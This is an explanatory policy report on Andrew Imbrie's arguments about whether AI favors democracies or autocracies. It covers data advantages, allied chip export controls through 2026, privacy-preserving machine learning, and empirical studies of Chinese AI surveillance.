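# Andrew Imbrie on whether democracies or autocracies will gain more from AI

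## The supposed data advantage of autocracies and Imbrie's 2020 answer

Andrew Imbrie, an American scholar of foreign policy and technology, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) does not inherently favor autocracies, and that democracies can compete with China without copying its methods. An autocracy here means a state without free elections that can remove its rulers or independent courts that can check them. China is the main example. Imbrie was responding to a view that had gained ground in the late 2010s, when several well-known technologists and writers argued that AI would favor governments that could collect data on everyone and use it as they pleased. He published his first detailed response, written with two co-authors, in January 2020.

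Imbrie came to AI from diplomacy. According to his Georgetown University faculty profile, *William Imbrie*, he served from 2013 to 2017 on the State Department's policy planning staff and as a speechwriter to Secretary of State John Kerry. He later became a senior fellow at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center, and advised the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal panel. He then joined the US Mission to the United Nations as senior adviser on cyber and emerging technology to the ambassador and deputy ambassador. He now holds the Gracias Chair in Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown's School of Foreign Service. He wrote most of his work on AI with co-authors, who share credit for its claims. They include Ben Buchanan, with whom he wrote the book *The New Fire* (2022).

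### The case that AI favors autocrats

In deep learning, the method behind most current AI, a program learns from examples instead of following rules that people wrote for it. In CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, Buchanan calls the three inputs to this process the AI triad: data, algorithms and computing power. The data are the examples. The algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers when it gets an example wrong, and computing power limits how many adjustments a developer can make. A country with plenty of one input may therefore gain little from it if its developers are short of another.

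Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, thought that data had become the input that mattered. His slogan, used in a New York talk recorded in Asia Society's *Data Is the New Oil. And China Is the New Saudi Arabia* (2018), was that data is the new oil and China the new Saudi Arabia. Stanford Engineering's *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?* describes another talk in which he gave his reasoning. He argued that the last great breakthrough, deep learning, was already nine years old and that researchers everywhere understood it reasonably well. The remaining work was building products, and for most products young engineers would do as well as famous scientists. China had those engineers, along with a government that supported AI companies more and regulated them less. It also had a huge population that used mobile apps and payments far more than Americans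 did, which produced more data. His conclusion depends heavily on research having slowed down. If big discoveries were still to come, top researchers would matter again, and Lee granted that the United States had been responsible for the key discoveries so far.

Lee was also talking about China's size and phone habits more than its form of government. The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the general argument in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. In the twentieth century no central office could process everything fast enough to decide well, which is part of why the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. In Harari's view, machine learning removes that bottleneck and works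 better the more information it has. A government that ignored privacy and put everything about a billion people into one database would get much better algorithms than one with partial information on a million. If it ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and hand over their medical records, it would gain an immense lead in medical research.

AI also reduces the manpower needed for surveillance. Harari says that software sifting phone calls, posts and movements in the West Bank lets surprisingly few Israeli soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians. He counts Israel among several democracies building such systems, so these tools are not limited to dictatorships. Autocrats can also tell companies what to do. *The Geopolitics of Data* points out that the Chinese government, unlike the American one, can requisition large stores of commercial data for military use. In Axios'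 *Artificial intelligence is giving tyrants a brand new advantage*, Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain and later led AI work at the Chinese company Baidu, suggested that data and fast computing could move information to the center quickly enough for central planning to begin to challenge the free market.

These claims are stronger together because they form a loop. A state that needs nobody's consent collects more data and passes it to companies it can direct. The companies build better recognition systems, which the state buys and uses to watch more people with fewer officers, collecting still more data. In a democracy, law and voters would interrupt the loop at the first step, when the state collects the data.

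Nicholas Wright, a neuroscientist who works on technology, was one of those who doubted at the time that autocracies had an advantage. He told Axios that democracies and autocracies had both harnessed radical new technologies in the past, and that AI did not clearly favor either. He thought vast systems of control would be expensive to run. The costs might turn out low enough for autocracies to compete with liberal democracies, but that was "still just a bet."

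### What the January 2020 brief found

In *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) compared the United States and China on twelve counts, from chips to military power. They concluded that neither country had a "definitive or generalized advantage" in data. They argued that one can compare strengths in data only for a given sector, application or company. They also argued that rules that make data available and help agencies combine it may matter more than how much data exists.

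They acknowledged that China had more than 800 million mobile internet users, and that all-purpose apps such as WeChat record daily life in unusual detail, which helps Chinese firms in fields like online shopping. They also cited a projection that China would hold as much as 30 percent of the world's data by 2030, which came from a 2017 publication by CCID, a Chinese research body, though they called such estimates crude. But they noted that vague new privacy rules can hold firms back, and that Chinese officials have trouble combining datasets across companies and levels of government, so China did not have the single database on a billion people that Harari described.

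The brief's best point for the American side concerns the variety of its data. The most valuable US technology companies earned most of their revenue abroad, while their Chinese counterparts earned nearly all of theirs at home. From monthly user figures, the three authors judged that the American firms had at least as many users of different nationalities as comparable Chinese firms. A program trained on many kinds of faces, accents and streets handles new ones better. The US military also has sensors around the world that gather more data, from more places and with greater precision, than those of its nearest rivals. But the US government, like China's, is criticized for poor data integration. Much of what the military gathers sits in separate systems or in an unusable form, and the government often cannot get data held by private companies.

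This evidence is enough to refute an argument based only on the number of users. It does less to show how much better a model becomes with one country's data than with the other's, which the brief did not measure. The point about foreign users can also weaken as Chinese apps gain users abroad. Matt Sheehan, an analyst whose framework Imbrie and colleagues recommended, had reached a similar view the year before by comparing the quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access of each country's data. He found the two countries tied even on quantity, according to South China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*, though the newspaper described his paper as more a framework than quantitative research.

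Comparing two countries is also an awkward way to test a claim about two kinds of government. China's 800 million users reflect the size of its population, and India, a democracy, has about as many people. American companies' foreign customers reflect commercial success, and neither fact has much to do with whether a country is a democracy. The power to collect data without consent and decide who gets it does belong to autocracy, but the brief contains little about what that power is worth.

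On the other inputs, the authors did not expect anyone to hold a durable lead in algorithms, because researchers publish their work and share their software. They rated the United States ahead in chips, with help from its allies. For talent, they cited a Tsinghua University count of 28,536 AI specialists in the United States and 18,232 in China in late 2017. The gap was proportionally much wider among the most cited researchers, at 5,518 to 977. But the American lead depended on foreigners, who made up more than two-thirds of graduate students in computer science and electrical engineering, and the authors warned that restrictive immigration policy was putting that lead at risk.

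They also doubted that large datasets would remain as important. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without records of human games. Harari's essay describes the program at length as a sign of how creative machines had become, but doesn't mention that it weakens his argument about a billion-person database. The example only partly answers him, because a computer can generate unlimited chess games from the exact rules but can't generate data from real patients.

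### Why a billion payments do not help to find a ship

A navy that wants a program to tell destroyers from tankers in satellite photographs needs to train it on photographs labeled with the right answer. The program guesses the type of ship, compares its guess with the label, and adjusts the weight it gives to various patterns of pixels. Phone payment records, even billions of them, would be useless for this training because they list a buyer, a shop, a sum and a time but contain no pictures of ships.

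Even for a task that suits payment data, additional records of the same kind help less and less. Suppose one payment in a thousand is fraudulent and a bank wants to estimate that rate. The typical error of the estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of records. It is about 3 percent of the true rate with a million records and about 0.1 percent with a billion, so a thousand times the data makes the estimate roughly thirty times more precise, though it was probably good enough already. Very large datasets do help with rare events, which supports the case for scale. But the bank might learn more from a smaller dataset from a country where thieves work differently.

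Data carries over from one task to another to varying degrees. A program trained on ordinary photographs can already pick out edges and shapes, so it needs fewer pictures of ships to recognize them. But CSET's *Messier than Oil* concludes that military systems need data from the particular environment in which they will operate, and that commercial data and models transfer poorly to them. *The Geopolitics of Data*, which summarizes that research, uses the example of a self-driving tank on shell-pocked ground, for which data from civilian traffic would be useless. For any given application, the CSET researchers give the advantage to whichever country first has the relevant data stored, cleaned, labeled and ready for training. These findings support Imbrie and his co-authors, but they come from the center where he worked, so they are not quite independent.

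### A test: police cameras and Chinese software firms

In face recognition, unlike in the ship problem, police tracking a suspect across a city and a shop tracking customers across its floor need nearly the same program, and the police have far more video. This is where autocratic data collection should be most likely to help companies, and Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) found in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* that it does help them.

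The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make face-recognition software, and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to the official register in which Chinese firms record new software. They could not see what data a firm received, so they inferred it. A contract counted as "data-rich" if it came from a public security agency in a prefecture with more surveillance cameras per person than the median, and as "data-scarce" if the prefecture had fewer. They then compared each firm's output before and after its first such contract, and compared that change between the two groups:

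$$y_{it} = \sum_T \beta_{1T}\,T_{it}\,Data_i + \sum_T \beta_{2T}\,T_{it} + \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of commercial products that firm $i$ has released by half-year $t$, $T_{it}$ is how long before or after the contract that half-year falls, and $Data_i$ equals 1 if the contract was data-rich. The terms $\alpha_t$ and $\gamma_i$ account for whatever affects all firms at once and for permanent differences between firms, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the remaining error. The coefficient of interest, $\beta_{1T}$, is the extra output associated with a data-rich contract. Every firm in the comparison had won police work, so the comparison largely removes the effects of a government contract's prestige and money.

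Three years after the contract, firms with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a gain of 20.2 percent over their pre-contract level. They had also released 2.9 more products for government use, a gain of 51.9 percent. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), David Yang says that a firm does not have to choose between police and commercial work, because the same algorithm serves both customers.

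The result holds up well. The two groups were on similar paths before their contracts, and the gap remains when Beraja and colleagues exclude Beijing and Shanghai, exclude contracts from a firm's home province, or count only major releases. But firms with data-scarce contracts also released about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, so most of the growth that followed a police contract occurred even without the richer camera network, although even a data-scarce contract brings some data.

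The study has limits as evidence about regimes. It covers one industry, where the state's data happen to suit the commercial product almost perfectly. It uses camera density as a proxy for data that the economists never observed, and the number of registered products is a poor measure of their quality. Most importantly, every firm in the study is Chinese. The comparison shows that more government data helped some Chinese firms more than others, but it cannot show that Chinese firms gained on American ones. Beraja and colleagues leave open whether surveillance states have a comparative advantage in AI.

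So the study fits the 2020 brief's rule that one must judge data separately for each application, and the brief had already listed face recognition among China's strengths. The study also adds good evidence, which the brief lacked, that a state's surveillance of its citizens can spill over into commercial innovation, so at least one part of the autocratic loop is real. It is less clear whether a country must be an autocracy to benefit this way, since democracies also hold large stores of health and satellite data. Yang told Harvard Magazine that Western governments could treat access to such data as public infrastructure, like roads, while keeping basic privacy protections.

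### Data and the leading models since 2025

Face recognition is a narrow product, and the competition has since moved to general-purpose models. Recent work offers judgments on how far data limits these models, but no measurement that would settle the question. Buchanan, who joined the Biden White House in 2021, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* in late 2025 that events had confirmed his belief that computing power is central. He was judging his own forecast, so he is not a neutral source. If he is right, though, a country with too few chips cannot make up for the shortage with plentiful data, and Lee's comparison of data to oil fails for the models that now matter most.

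Chinese policy suggests that in China, too, owning data does not guarantee profiting from it. The government has formally designated data a "factor of production," an economist's term for a basic input such as land or labor. According to the Trivium China Podcast, it is also pursuing a broad strategy to draw economic value from data, which it would probably not need if a large population were enough.

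Data still matters, especially to armed forces. Emily Goldman, a strategist at the US National Security Agency, and Robert Grossman, a data scientist at the University of Chicago, think militaries hurrying to deploy AI are pursuing the wrong goal. They want militaries to seek "analytic superiority," the ability to collect and process data, build models from it and get those models into working military systems (Goldman and Grossman 2026). Collecting data is not enough by itself, and Imbrie and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that the Pentagon often did no more than that.

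## The response he proposed from 2020 through allies, chip controls and privacy technology

If neither country had a general advantage in data, American policymakers had to look for one elsewhere. A month after the January brief, Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2020) proposed looking to allies in *Agile Alliances*. They asked how the United States could work with its partners to steer AI toward liberal democratic values and guard against its authoritarian use. They worried most about digital authoritarianism, a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control people. They thought a group of allies would have an advantage over any country that tried to build up AI alone. They also warned Washington not to copy China's state-driven model of development, in which China invests in other countries in return for access to their markets.

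They proposed ten initiatives under three aims:

| Aim | Initiatives |
|---|---|
| Defend | Stop leaks of sensitive technical information; coordinate the screening of foreign investments; exploit chokepoints in the supply of chips |
| Network | Share non-sensitive government data; invest in privacy-preserving machine learning; make allied military systems work together; fund joint research; train and exchange AI specialists |
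| Project | Shape global norms and standards; build digital infrastructure with developing countries |

Some of these proposals were modest extensions of existing work. The United States, Britain and France already shared data to predict when C-130J transport aircraft would need repairs, and the authors suggested adding other aircraft and countries. Others were far more ambitious, such as a common market for AI in which allies would certify companies that respected privacy and democratic values. Chips and privacy technology matter most for the contest with China, because China could not make the chips for itself, and privacy technology offers a way to use data without copying how China collects it.

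The authors acknowledged that relying on allies involves a trade-off between capability and dependency. Allies bring researchers, money and factories that the United States lacks, but when a country relies on a network, other members gain power over that country. Their example was SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. The United States had used it to strengthen sanctions on Iran, and China was exploring alternatives. They recommended a wider range of partners and a stronger industrial base at home, though they did not expect these steps to remove the risk.

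### The evidence behind the choice of partners

The authors began with 38 countries and jurisdictions that had a defense agreement or strategic partnership with the United States and had written, or planned to write, a national AI strategy. They compared them on capability, such as patents and chip production, and on compatibility with American interests and values. They used 84 measures in all, 5 to 15 for each initiative, and named the six best partners for each initiative.

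Some of the measures are very rough. To help judge how much a government cared about privacy, the authors counted how often the word "privacy" appeared in its AI strategy. India and Britain both scored zero, but the authors still recommended them as partners in privacy research and conceded that both probably cared deeply about the subject.

The survey of allied officials is weaker still. In late 2019 the authors sent it to 60 officials in 27 countries and the European Union, whom they found through agency websites and referrals rather than random sampling. Fifteen replied, from 11 countries and the EU. No one from Canada, India, Israel, the Netherlands or Singapore replied, though all five are recommended partners, and Taiwan was not surveyed. Of the six partners recommended for the chip initiative, only Japan and South Korea had replied, through one official each.

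The replies are individual opinions. Twelve of the fifteen officials said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. The three who had doubts represented the EU, Germany and France. The officials also cared more about cost than privacy in international software contracts, which is a problem for a strategy that relies on privacy to win customers away from cheap Chinese products.

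### Where the chip supply chain narrows

Advanced chips are made in several stages, usually in different countries. A company such as Nvidia designs the circuit. Other companies build the manufacturing equipment, including photolithography machines, which use light to print the circuit's pattern onto silicon. A fabrication plant, or fab, then uses this equipment to turn the design into chips in hundreds of steps. A stage is a chokepoint if so few firms or countries control it that they can deny others access.

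All three stages had chokepoints in 2020. American firms dominated the design of graphics processors, which developers use to train most AI models. Japan and the Netherlands were the only allies that could make advanced photolithography machines. Firms from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States owned all the fabs that made leading-edge AI chips at scale. Taiwan alone had about 69 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips, by a measure weighted toward the most advanced production.

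A country that masters one stage of chip production still needs the others. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had designed its own AI chip, but a Chinese designer still needed a leading-edge fab, and a new fab in China would need foreign machines. The January brief gave the example of Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese chipmaker that lost access to vital equipment and virtually had to stop production after the United States sanctioned it in October 2018.

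In February, Imbrie and colleagues recommended targeting these chokepoints with export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods or services to foreign buyers. They wanted the United States to work with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict equipment exports, and with Taiwan and South Korea on the terms for exporting finished chips. They said the goal was to keep China dependent on imported AI chips. China was already spending more than $260 billion a year on foreign semiconductors, about one and a half times what it spent on foreign oil. Such a policy could have let Chinese companies keep buying chips while the allies kept the revenue and the power to cut off supply.

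In the January brief, Imbrie and two colleagues had explained why that power might not last. Controls could hurt Chinese technology companies soon, because a chip industry takes years to build and its skills are hard to acquire. But American companies also needed Chinese customers. If Washington used controls too often, American firms might lose those customers to foreign competitors or move operations abroad to escape the rules. When the United States had acted alone and other suppliers existed, China had usually found substitutes quickly. Earlier restrictions on the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE had also made Beijing more determined to build its own industry. Slower progress in conventional chips could make the leaders easier to catch. They therefore wanted policymakers to use the chokepoints sparingly.

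### Chip controls from 2022 to November 2026

Washington went further than this. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, describes a long but uneven tightening of controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

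Chinese companies also found ways around the rules. Some chips were smuggled into China, and in 2026 federal prosecutors brought a case over $2.5 billion worth of servers. Renting chips was simpler because export law covered their sale but not their use over the internet. A Chinese company could train a model on American chips in a Malaysian data center, for example, without importing anything.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a regulatory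 measure of computing speed. That equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022 and rate about 16,000 each. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster into small ones on paper. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to get a license.

The first reports suggest that the rule matters. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. Another developer, Z.AI, had already missed its November date for a new flagship model. One source said the new rule could delay the model into 2027, but attributed part of the existing delay to American companies'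 defenses against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. These accounts appeared a week after the rule took effect, so they reflect companies' expectations. The rule's effect will also be hard to separate from that of the campaign against distillation, since both affect the same companies at once.

### Do controls help China in the long run?

Six months before the rule, the American AI company Anthropic argued for tighter controls in *2028* (2026). It said the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if they stopped chip smuggling, overseas access and distillation. It put the existing American lead at several months or more. Anthropic cited an analysis that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. It noted that executives at leading Chinese labs complain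 of having too few chips.

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would profit if they fell behind, so its policy advice deserves some suspicion. The production figures are better evidence than its forecast, which is part of a hypothetical scenario for 2028. The figures suggest that the chokepoint has held so far, despite heavy Chinese spending that began years before the 2022 controls.

Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter export controls strengthen the system they are supposed to weaken. When companies cannot buy enough foreign chips, they depend more on Chinese ones, which local governments subsidize. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it doesn't. Companies that rely on this support have more reason to follow the state's priorities.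 They also look for any way, including distillation, to reach the performance that will earn them more support. American officials respond to distillation by calling for tighter controls, which make foreign chips even scarcer.

Sun accepts that controls have raised Chinese costs and preserved part of the American lead. He also says that his loop works only while Chinese chips are good enough to train competitive models, and that relying on them will lead to failure if they fall too far behind. He thought China had not reached that point by May 2026.

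Overseas data centers complicate Sun's argument. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. While they could do that, they did not need subsidized Chinese chips, so the controls were probably pushing them toward the state less than Sun's loop implies. The November rule removes much of that access and should test his theory better than earlier controls did. Chinese companies may switch to domestic chips and draw closer to the government, or they may find those chips inadequate and slow down. Moonshot's expectation suggests a slowdown, at least at first.

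The 2020 warning about a backlash has come partly true. Kyle Chan, in congressional testimony that Sun quotes, said the controls had helped set off a national effort in China to build a nearly complete chip supply chain. So far that effort has not produced enough chips to replace the American ones. But the warning was about the longer term, and four years of controls is a short time in an industry where China had already spent two decades trying to catch up.

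### Learning from data without collecting it

Chip controls limit what China can do, but they don't address the advantage Harari feared autocracies would have, the power to put everyone's records in one place. To counter that advantage, Imbrie proposed privacy-preserving machine learning. Heston and Toner (2020), in *Have Your Data and Use It Too*, describe it as a collection of techniques that provide the benefits of machine learning while minimizing privacy concerns. In federated learning, for example, each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients' records and sends out only the changes to the model. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. Secure multi-party computation lets several organizations compute a joint result while each keeps its data secret.

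A simple version of secure multi-party computation needs only addition. Suppose three hospitals want to know how many cases of a rare disease they have treated in total, but none may reveal its own number. Hospital A has 120 cases, B has 85 and C has 240. They agree to keep only the last three digits of any sum, like an odometer that rolls over from 999 to 0. This works as long as the true total is below 1,000.

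Each hospital splits its count into three shares. A picks two numbers at random, 417 and 862, and then chooses 841 as the third, because the three add up to 2,120, which the odometer shows as 120. It keeps the first share and sends one each to B and C. The others do the same:

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| From A (120 cases) | 417 | 862 | 841 |
| From B (85 cases) | 293 | 506 | 286 |
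| From C (240 cases) | 738 | 155 | 347 |
| Last three digits of the sum | 448 | 523 | 474 |

Each hospital adds up the column of shares it holds and announces only the sum. The three sums add up to 1,445, so the total is 445 cases. The method works because every share appears in exactly one column, so adding the columns gives the same result as adding the rows. Hospital A has seen only one share from B, 293, which B could just as well have sent whether it had no cases or 900.

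Hospital A can still subtract its own 120 from the total and learn that B and C have 325 cases between them. If A and B compare notes, they can work out C's number exactly. The method cannot detect whether a hospital lied about its count. And if the hospitals repeat the calculation after one new patient arrives, the change in the total reveals that patient's diagnosis to anyone who knows about the arrival. Another technique, differential privacy, reduces this last risk by adding random noise to published results, which makes them less accurate.

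Multiplying numbers that several parties hold in shares requires them to exchange more messages than adding them does, and training a large model takes enormous numbers of multiplications. Homomorphic encryption needs fewer messages but much more computing. In *Privacy Is Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2022), Imbrie, Baer and colleagues acknowledged these demands and called for better algorithms, specialized chips and computing credits for researchers. Privacy technology therefore depends partly on the chip advantage, since a country with more computing power can use it more easily.

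In 2022, Imbrie and his co-authors granted that China had advantages in scale. They wanted democracies to concentrate on their strengths, such as medical research and energy, and to combine data across borders without building a central store of it. They expected the first countries to adopt privacy technology widely to have an advantage in setting the rules for private data-sharing networks. They wanted governments to fund free, open-source protocols because, if every American hospital ran the same firm's proprietary software, that firm could end up controlling the country's cancer data. According to Democracy Digest's *PETs’ potential*, they also asked for new laws, ethical reviews of data sharing and frank public discussion of how governments and companies should use the technology.

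Those last requests matter because the mathematics protects records without limiting how people use the results. Police forces could use federated learning to train a face-recognition program together without exchanging photographs, and the program would still recognize faces in a crowd. *You Still See Me* (2024) explains that many privacy rights apply only to personal data, so companies have an incentive to use techniques that take their data outside the law's scope.

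These privacy methods don't depend on democratic government, and they might also help Chinese officials combine their scattered datasets. Democracies would gain an advantage only if they had more data that people would otherwise refuse to share, or if foreign partners trusted their safeguards more. Both seem plausible, but Imbrie and his co-authors did not measure either.

Progress has been slow. Barez, Friend and colleagues found in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) that mainstream machine learning research still paid only limited attention to safeguards such as differential privacy and federated learning. In June 2026, Scott and Pan reported in *Allies and partners* that the United States and its allies lacked common standards for secure data governance. They recommended that the allies develop such standards and share information in ways that preserve privacy, much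 as *Agile Alliances* had recommended six years earlier.

### Allies that worry about depending on Washington

America's allies now worry at least as much as Americans do about the trade-off between capability and dependency. Scott and Pan describe a fear in Europe and elsewhere that Washington could use a "kill switch" to shut down AI systems during a diplomatic dispute. Many governments want "digital sovereignty," or more control over the technology they depend on. Some require companies to store data within their borders, which makes it harder to pool data as Imbrie and his co-authors wanted, although methods that leave records where they are could help.

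The Trump administration has tried to meet this demand by offering to help partners build "sovereign AI" with American technology. *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026), from the Washington research center CNAS, points out that the chips, leading models and cloud services would mostly remain under American control. CNAS thinks the offer might have seemed reasonable in calmer times, but it is less attractive to countries that are in tariff disputes with the United States and doubt its commitments. In an introduction to essays on digital policy around the world, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that digital solidarity has given way to tech sovereignty.

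Chip controls add to the strain. In 2020 Imbrie and his co-authors recommended Singapore as one of six partners for exploiting the chip chokepoint. Under the November 2026 rule, buyers of advanced chips in Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Thailand now generally need a license, because American officials fear the chips will end up in China. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for buyers with American headquarters, but this is unlikely to reassure Singapore's government, which already worries about depending on American companies.

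Countries still cooperate, but now more through separate deals than through the broad network proposed in 2020. The United States has signed agreements with India on AI infrastructure and with Japan on critical materials, and a group of countries still works together on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. European governments have moved closer to the American view that AI rules should not hold back growth. Governments could still favor local companies over American ones in their own purchasing, but Scott and Pan judged that in early 2026 this was more a risk than a reality.

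## Surveillance and control in The New Fire, 2022

Imbrie's 2020 proposals all rested on the belief that democracies could still influence who gained most from AI. Buchanan and Imbrie (2022) defended that belief in *The New Fire*, published in March 2022. Both authors worked for the Biden administration by then. According to a note in Barnes & Noble's *The New Fire*, they had finished the book before entering government, and the book gives their own views, not official policy.

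In the title, they compare AI to fire, which is useful but can get out of control, rather than to electricity, the more common comparison. According to a review from the IET, a British engineering institution, they object to that comparison because people have had a couple of centuries to make electricity cheap and safe, and have not yet done the same for AI.

### The argument of the book

The central argument has three premises and a conclusion:

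1. AI can strengthen autocrats. It offers them surveillance and censorship at home, and disinformation, hacking and new weapons to use against other countries.
2. Technology does not fix political outcomes.
3. Democracies have strengths of their own, including innovation, allies and the ability to agree on shared norms for using AI.
4. Democracies can therefore gain more from AI than autocracies, if they choose well.

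For the first premise, the book cites China's use of AI in internal security. Ringquist (2024), a US Army officer, notes in his review *The New Fire* that the book's authors also assume autocrats would have fewer qualms about letting machines kill people. He quotes their second premise: "Technology is not deterministic; it shapes and is shaped by human choices and society." For the third, the authors write in their Democracy Digest summary that democracies can bring AI into their armed forces and intelligence services in ways that protect their values and put autocracies on the defensive.

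The second premise is easy to accept, but it helps both sides, since autocrats can make good choices too. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third. The conclusion is also hard to test because of its condition, which lets anyone blame a democratic failure on bad choices. To refute it, a critic would have to find an autocratic advantage that no sensible democratic policy could offset.

Buchanan and Imbrie divide the debate into three camps, which sometimes overlap. Reimagining the Future describes them in *The New Fire*, a reader's summary. Evangelists want to develop AI for everyone's benefit, especially in science. Warriors also want it for national security, to deter wars or win them. Cassandras, named after the Trojan priestess whose true prophecies nobody believed, think AI is less useful and more dangerous than its promoters expect.

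The camps disagree most sharply about autonomous weapons. According to *Book Review*, by the cyber analyst Voorhees, Cassandras say nobody can manage the risks of such weapons, while warriors say governments can. Warriors also say China will gain an advantage if it builds them and the United States doesn't. Many evangelists are reluctant to work with the military at all. This is a problem for democracies, but China can avoid it by compelling its companies to help.

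The last part of the book, "Wildfire," has two chapters, "Fear" and "Hope," whose titles match the two sides of the argument. Ringquist reports that the book ends by discussing how governments can use AI to monitor their populations and silence dissent. On the hopeful side, the authors say in their summary that democracies can set norms that guard against bias and protect civil liberties, and that democratic innovation can determine where the technology goes next. Voorhees says they also recommend changes to American education and immigration.

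### Staying in power and outcompeting rivals

AI could help an autocrat stay in power without making the country stronger than its rivals, though people debating the subject often merge the two questions. North Korea's rulers have kept power for decades while their country has fallen far behind South Korea.

The book's third premise mostly concerns national strength. Better laboratories in California might help the United States compete with China, but they do not protect a protester in Chengdu from police cameras. Democracies could therefore lead in AI while the technology kept autocrats in office. Buchanan and Imbrie's conclusion would still hold in that case, but AI would have done lasting harm to people living under those autocrats.

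### Chinese police purchases and later protests

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether AI helps an autocrat stay in power. Three of the four economists had written the earlier study of police cameras and software firms, and they studied the same Chinese companies again. They added data on 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020, taken from a database of news reports, and searched nearly three million government contracts for police purchases of AI.

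Local police bought more face recognition after unrest, mainly in the following quarter. Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists used the weather to check. A storm keeps people off the streets but has no obvious effect on how much software police buy. When the economists looked only at differences in unrest that local weather could explain, they found a similar increase in purchases. Police in these places also bought more high-resolution cameras. Forces that had acquired more AI then hired fewer officers and shifted toward skilled desk jobs.

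Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so the economists could not test whether it worked by simply comparing unrest in places with more and less of it. They used the weather again, looking at days when conditions usually bring people out to protest. Across China, unrest rose less on those days in cities whose police already owned more face recognition technology, as expected if the technology suppresses unrest. The economists did not find this pattern for AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools, so the explanation is probably not that cities with more technology are calmer in general.

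The suppliers also benefited. The economists looked at firms that won a first police contract in a place where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Within two years, these firms had produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, and some of the additional software was for commercial customers. Their likelihood of starting to export tripled. The economists detected no harm to firms without contracts. Unrest thus led police to buy AI, the AI reduced later unrest, and the sales helped the industry develop more AI.

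Beraja and colleagues limit their claims about this cycle. They infer a political motive from the timing of a purchase, not from direct evidence, and they call most of the new software minor invention. They do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI or its AI industry mainly to repression. Other features of autocracy, such as the risk that the state will seize a successful company, could outweigh the benefits. The unrest data stop in 2020, before the nationwide protests of 2022.

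The study is good evidence that surveillance helped local authorities keep order. Like the earlier study, it includes only Chinese firms, so it is weaker evidence that autocracy makes a country stronger than its rivals. The economists also cite DARPA, the American military research agency whose work led to the internet, as a democratic parallel. Government demand for security technology can support commercial innovation in both democracies and autocracies.

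### How rulers can mislead themselves

In *Spirals of Delusion*, a Foreign Affairs essay published six months after the book, the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI can seriously weaken autocracies. Every government, they say, has to find out whether its policies work. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties point out failures. An autocrat who silences them gains stability but loses the information. China's leaders long relied on statistics instead and promoted local officials whose regions grew quickly. Many officials responded by manipulating the figures or neglecting pollution and debt.

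Farrell and colleagues think machine learning may make this problem worse, although it appears to solve it by estimating the public mood without an election or a survey. Suppose police train a program to find likely dissidents from arrest records. If officers distrusted a minority and arrested its members more often, the program will rate that minority as dangerous. Police will then watch its members more closely and arrest more of them, and those arrests become new training data that seem to confirm the original prejudice.

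Democracies make this mistake too, but there the people affected can protest or seek redress with some chance of success. In an autocracy, the officials and the program may share a bias, and nobody can safely point it out. Automated censorship causes similar damage, because software that deletes complaints about a corrupt mayor also deletes a warning that the national leadership might have wanted.

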